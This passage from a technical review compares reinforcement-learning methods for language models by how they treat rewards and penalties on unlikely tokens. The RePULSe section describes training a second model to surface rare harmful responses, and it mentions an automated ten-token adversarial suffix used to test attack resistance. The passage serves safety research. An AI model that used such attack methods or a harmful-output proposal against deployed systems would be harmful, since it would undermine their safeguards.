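Training on other problems can make a correct answer that was not sampled even less likely. Nguyen and colleagues sampled correct solutions from the original models and found that the log-likelihood of these solutions fell during training. Larger falls were associated with larger drops in the share of test problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. The Qwen2.5-Math models also gradually stopped writing code to solve problems. Reasoning in ordinary language had worked better on the training problems, but code had worked better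 on the Minerva benchmark.

The proposed remedy, SELF, trains only on problems for which the model's most likely answer is wrong. It also adds ordinary supervised training on the original model's responses to preserve what the model could already do. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on Minerva, followed by the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
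|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8%, 70.7% | 24.0%, 65.1% | 23.1%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6%, 66.9% | 29.4%, 60.7% | 30.4%, 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3%, 49.3% | 15.8%, 50.7% | 17.0%, 57.4% |

SELF kept most of GRPO's gain on single attempts and solved more problems over many attempts. These results don't show how much of the effect came from choosing harder problems and how much from the supervised training. Neither change gives unlikely tokens more weight, so a developer can protect unlikely answers without amplifying every unlikely token in them.

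### Four kinds of update

Rewards and penalties on unlikely tokens have opposite effects on the rest of the prediction. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* classifies updates by the sign of the advantage and by whether the sampled token is a "peak", with a probability at least as high as the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens at that position, or a "valley", with a lower one.

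In the earlier five-token example of squeezing, the sum is 0.536, so A, at 0.70, is a peak, and the other four tokens, including B at 0.20, are valleys. If a hundred tokens were equally likely, the sum would be 0.01 and all of them would count as peaks. A valley is therefore unlikely relative to its context, but its probability is not necessarily close to zero.

The theory predicts how each kind of update usually changes entropy when the steps are small. The researchers tested these predictions by training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics with one kind of update at a time.

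| Update | Entropy | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on a peak | Falls | Stable, but stops improving early |
| Reward on a valley | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalty on a peak | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalty on a valley | Falls | Improves at first, then collapses into confident or repetitive text |

Rewarding a valley raises entropy partly because it can raise the probability of other unlikely tokens. In the five-token example, a small positive update on E also makes B, C and D more likely, and only A becomes less likely.

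Penalties on unlikely tokens counteract this spread. The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on questions that require searching text and tables, and compared two clipping limits for penalised tokens. The stricter limit removed more penalties on unlikely tokens, because their probability ratios vary most, and training collapsed with high entropy. Stricter clipping did not make training more stable in Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-4B either. These results are evidence against removing penalties from unlikely tokens while leaving the other updates in place, though clipping doesn't select tokens by probability alone.

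The paper's own method, WAPO, goes further and removes the penalties on both likely and unlikely tokens, so the model learns only from responses that score above their group's average. WAPO remained stable in all the main experiments, and on one search-based question set it beat the next best stable method by 9.9% with Qwen3-4B and 3.2% with Gemma3-4B. It roughly matched the other methods in mathematics, but the Qwen model trained on one mathematics dataset scored 38.4% on the 2025 AIME competition with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO.

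### Training on a fifth of the tokens

If large gradients were mostly noise, a model should learn poorly from the tokens that produce them. Lv and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping only the 20% of tokens with the highest estimated gradients. Measuring each token's gradient would take too much computation, so their method, GMTS, estimates it by multiplying the entropy of the prediction by the size of the token's coefficient in the loss. The coefficient is close to the advantage unless clipping has set it to zero.

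The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Math model and method | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Top 20% by GMTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, DAPO | 41.1% | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 38.8% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| 7B, DAPO | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| 7B, GRPO | 49.5% | 46.4% | 49.8% |

GMTS also beat selection by entropy in coding and common-sense tests, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Its advantage over training on every token was often small, and all the experiments used the same single random seed. The reverse experiment, in which the 1.5B model trained with DAPO on the bottom 80% of tokens, gave a clearer result. Accuracy was only 34.7%, so most of the useful signal was evidently in the top 20%.

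The estimate misses some of the largest gradients, so these results do not show that the least likely tokens are the most useful. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999 and the model samples the only alternative, at 0.001. The logit gradient is then near its maximum, but the entropy is 0.008. At a position with ten equally likely options, the entropy is 2.3, so GMTS scores a token sampled there about 290 times higher for the same advantage, although its logit gradient is smaller. GMTS therefore tends to select tokens at uncertain positions and leave out those that contradict a confident prediction.

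### Harmful outputs that stop appearing

Safety is a different reason to seek out rare outputs. Once a harmful response has become very unlikely, on-policy training almost never samples it, and so almost never penalises it directly. Training can still lower its probability indirectly, by penalising similar responses.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find such responses. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution over responses y to each prompt:

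target(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(−β · r(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the main model gives the response, r(y) is its reward, and β is a positive constant. The second model, called the proposal, learns to sample from this target, but does so imperfectly, so the method reweights its samples by the ratio of the target to the proposal's probability. The method then trains the main model to lower the log-probability of those responses, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own samples. An unlikelihood penalty would be far too weak here because it shrinks as the output's probability falls.

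The factor π(y) keeps the search on responses that the main model might give. If two responses are equally harmful, but one has a probability of one in a million and the other one in 10²⁰, the target makes the first 10¹⁴ times as likely as the second. Without this factor, the proposal could concentrate on long strings of abuse that the main model would almost never produce. The target also changes during training, so when one response becomes much less likely, the search shifts to others.

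The constant β determines how rare a failure can be before the method no longer mainly penalises it. If harmful responses score 10 points below ordinary ones and β is one, the target raises their probability relative to ordinary ones by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Once their combined probability falls below about 1 in 22,000, most of the target consists of ordinary responses, and the extra penalties start to fall mostly on those.

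### What RePULSe achieved

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and responses of at most two tokens. They defined a bad output as one containing a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. The responses were short enough that they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept lowering it, to far below the level the other methods reached, with almost the same average reward.

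Two larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with up to 100 tokens. The researchers trained both models on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful answers, and counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. They compared how often each method produced bad responses at a given average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. RePULSe gave a better trade-off for the 1B model, but for the 135M model only at the lower rates of bad responses.

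RePULSe needs samples from both models at each step. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. It still did better than the other methods, but the researchers had chosen drift penalties strong enough that training would be nearly finished within their budget. With weaker penalties, the main model was still improving, and RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that made twice as many updates. Its advantage therefore depends on the main model having little left to gain from ordinary training.

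RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers used an automated method to find a ten-token string that provokes a bad answer when added to a prompt. These attacks succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the test covered only ten prompts.

Nobody has shown that the method works on failures as rare as one in a million. The evaluation used 50,000 responses from each trained 135M model and 10,000 from each trained 1B model, too few to measure such a rate. The reward model that guided training was also used to classify responses as bad, so the results provide little evidence about harms it fails to recognise. The method may be even harder to apply to larger models that already behave well, because the proposal has few bad responses to learn from. A capable proposal would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it is trained to produce harmful text.

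### Why damping and keeping can both help

Researchers on the two sides mostly changed different parts of the signal and measured different things, as the table shows. In every study except Zhao and colleagues', the outputs come from the model being trained or a slightly earlier version of it.

| Study | Outputs affected | Change to the signal | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | All tokens, with the strongest effect on the least likely | Weakens rewards and penalties | Accuracy |
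| *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* | Tokens much less likely than their context suggests | Weakens rewards | Accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | Unlikely tokens that are at least 2% as likely as the top one | Opposes penalties | Accuracy and stability |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answers to problems that the model usually gets wrong | Trains only on those problems | Problems solved in many attempts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Low-reward responses from a second model | Adds penalties | Rate of bad responses |

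The difference depends partly on how unlikely the tokens are. Huang and colleagues protect tokens with probabilities of around 0.02 or more when the model is confident. The vocabulary pruning that stabilised another training run removed only tokens less than 1/440,000 as likely as the most likely one. A developer could do both. The logit gradient is nearly the same size for both groups because it levels off at low probabilities, so a useful filter has to compare the token with its context.

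*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* makes that comparison using entropy. Its method, TACO, weakens the reward on a token with probability p when

p < α · e^(−H)

where H is the entropy of the prediction and α is a constant between zero and one. The quantity e^H acts as a count of the plausible options. With α at 0.1, for example, the limit is 0.1 where the model is nearly certain and 0.001 where it has a hundred equal options. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) likewise compares a token's log-probability with the average for its position, because over-emphasising unlikely tokens can destabilise training but removing them can limit exploration.

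TACO leaves every penalty unchanged and never reduces a reward to zero, so the model can still learn a useful rare token that keeps appearing in correct answers. TACO, which damps rewards according to context, also improved scores more than the reweighting of Yang and colleagues, which damps by probability alone. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 28.6% with GRPO, 29.6% with the reweighting, and 31.8% with TACO. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 40.6%, 41.7% and 43.8%, respectively.

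The paper attributes TACO's benefit to stopping GRPO from rewarding mistakes inside correct solutions, but the reason may be different. An AI annotator found thousands of tokens in erroneous passages of rewarded responses, but the paper's count doesn't show how many of them were unlikely. WAPO's analysis suggests that rewarding unlikely tokens spreads probability to other unlikely tokens. If so, weakening those rewards would make training more stable even if the tokens were correct.

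The evidence for damping is based on average accuracy over a few hundred problems, so it is a poor guide to rare failures. Average accuracy can rise while a model loses answers that it would have found once in 256 attempts, as happened with the Qwen models on Minerva. It would also barely change if the model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful response.

### Where the studies still conflict

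Studies disagree mainly about penalties on unlikely tokens. Huang and colleagues try to offset these penalties, but the WAPO clipping experiment suggests that removing too many of them leads to collapse. The findings may differ because entropy was low in one failure and high in the other. GRPO lost entropy as it collapsed in Huang and colleagues' study, so further penalties on unlikely tokens would have made the problem worse. In the WAPO experiment, training collapsed with high entropy, which those penalties would have helped to contain. *STARE* (2026), which also sorts tokens by advantage and by how surprising they are, adjusts their weights to hold entropy near a target. No experiment has yet shown that the difference in entropy explains the conflicting findings. Showing this would require testing both interventions on the same model.

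Researchers also disagree about whether training needs penalties at all. WAPO did well without any, but Deng, Ren and colleagues found that removing them slightly lowered average accuracy in mathematics. The two sets of experiments used different models, tasks and clipping limits.

The value of likely tokens is just as unsettled. Yang and colleagues regard these tokens' gradients as essential and try to stop unlikely tokens from overwhelming them, while Lv and colleagues discarded four-fifths of all tokens, most of them presumably likely ones, without losing accuracy. This may be partly because GMTS also discards unlikely tokens where the model is confident, which would remove some of the interference Yang and colleagues observed. But GMTS selects tokens by entropy and advantage, and Yang and colleagues weight them by probability, so neither study shows how much a model would learn from its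 likely tokens if the disruptive unlikely ones were removed.
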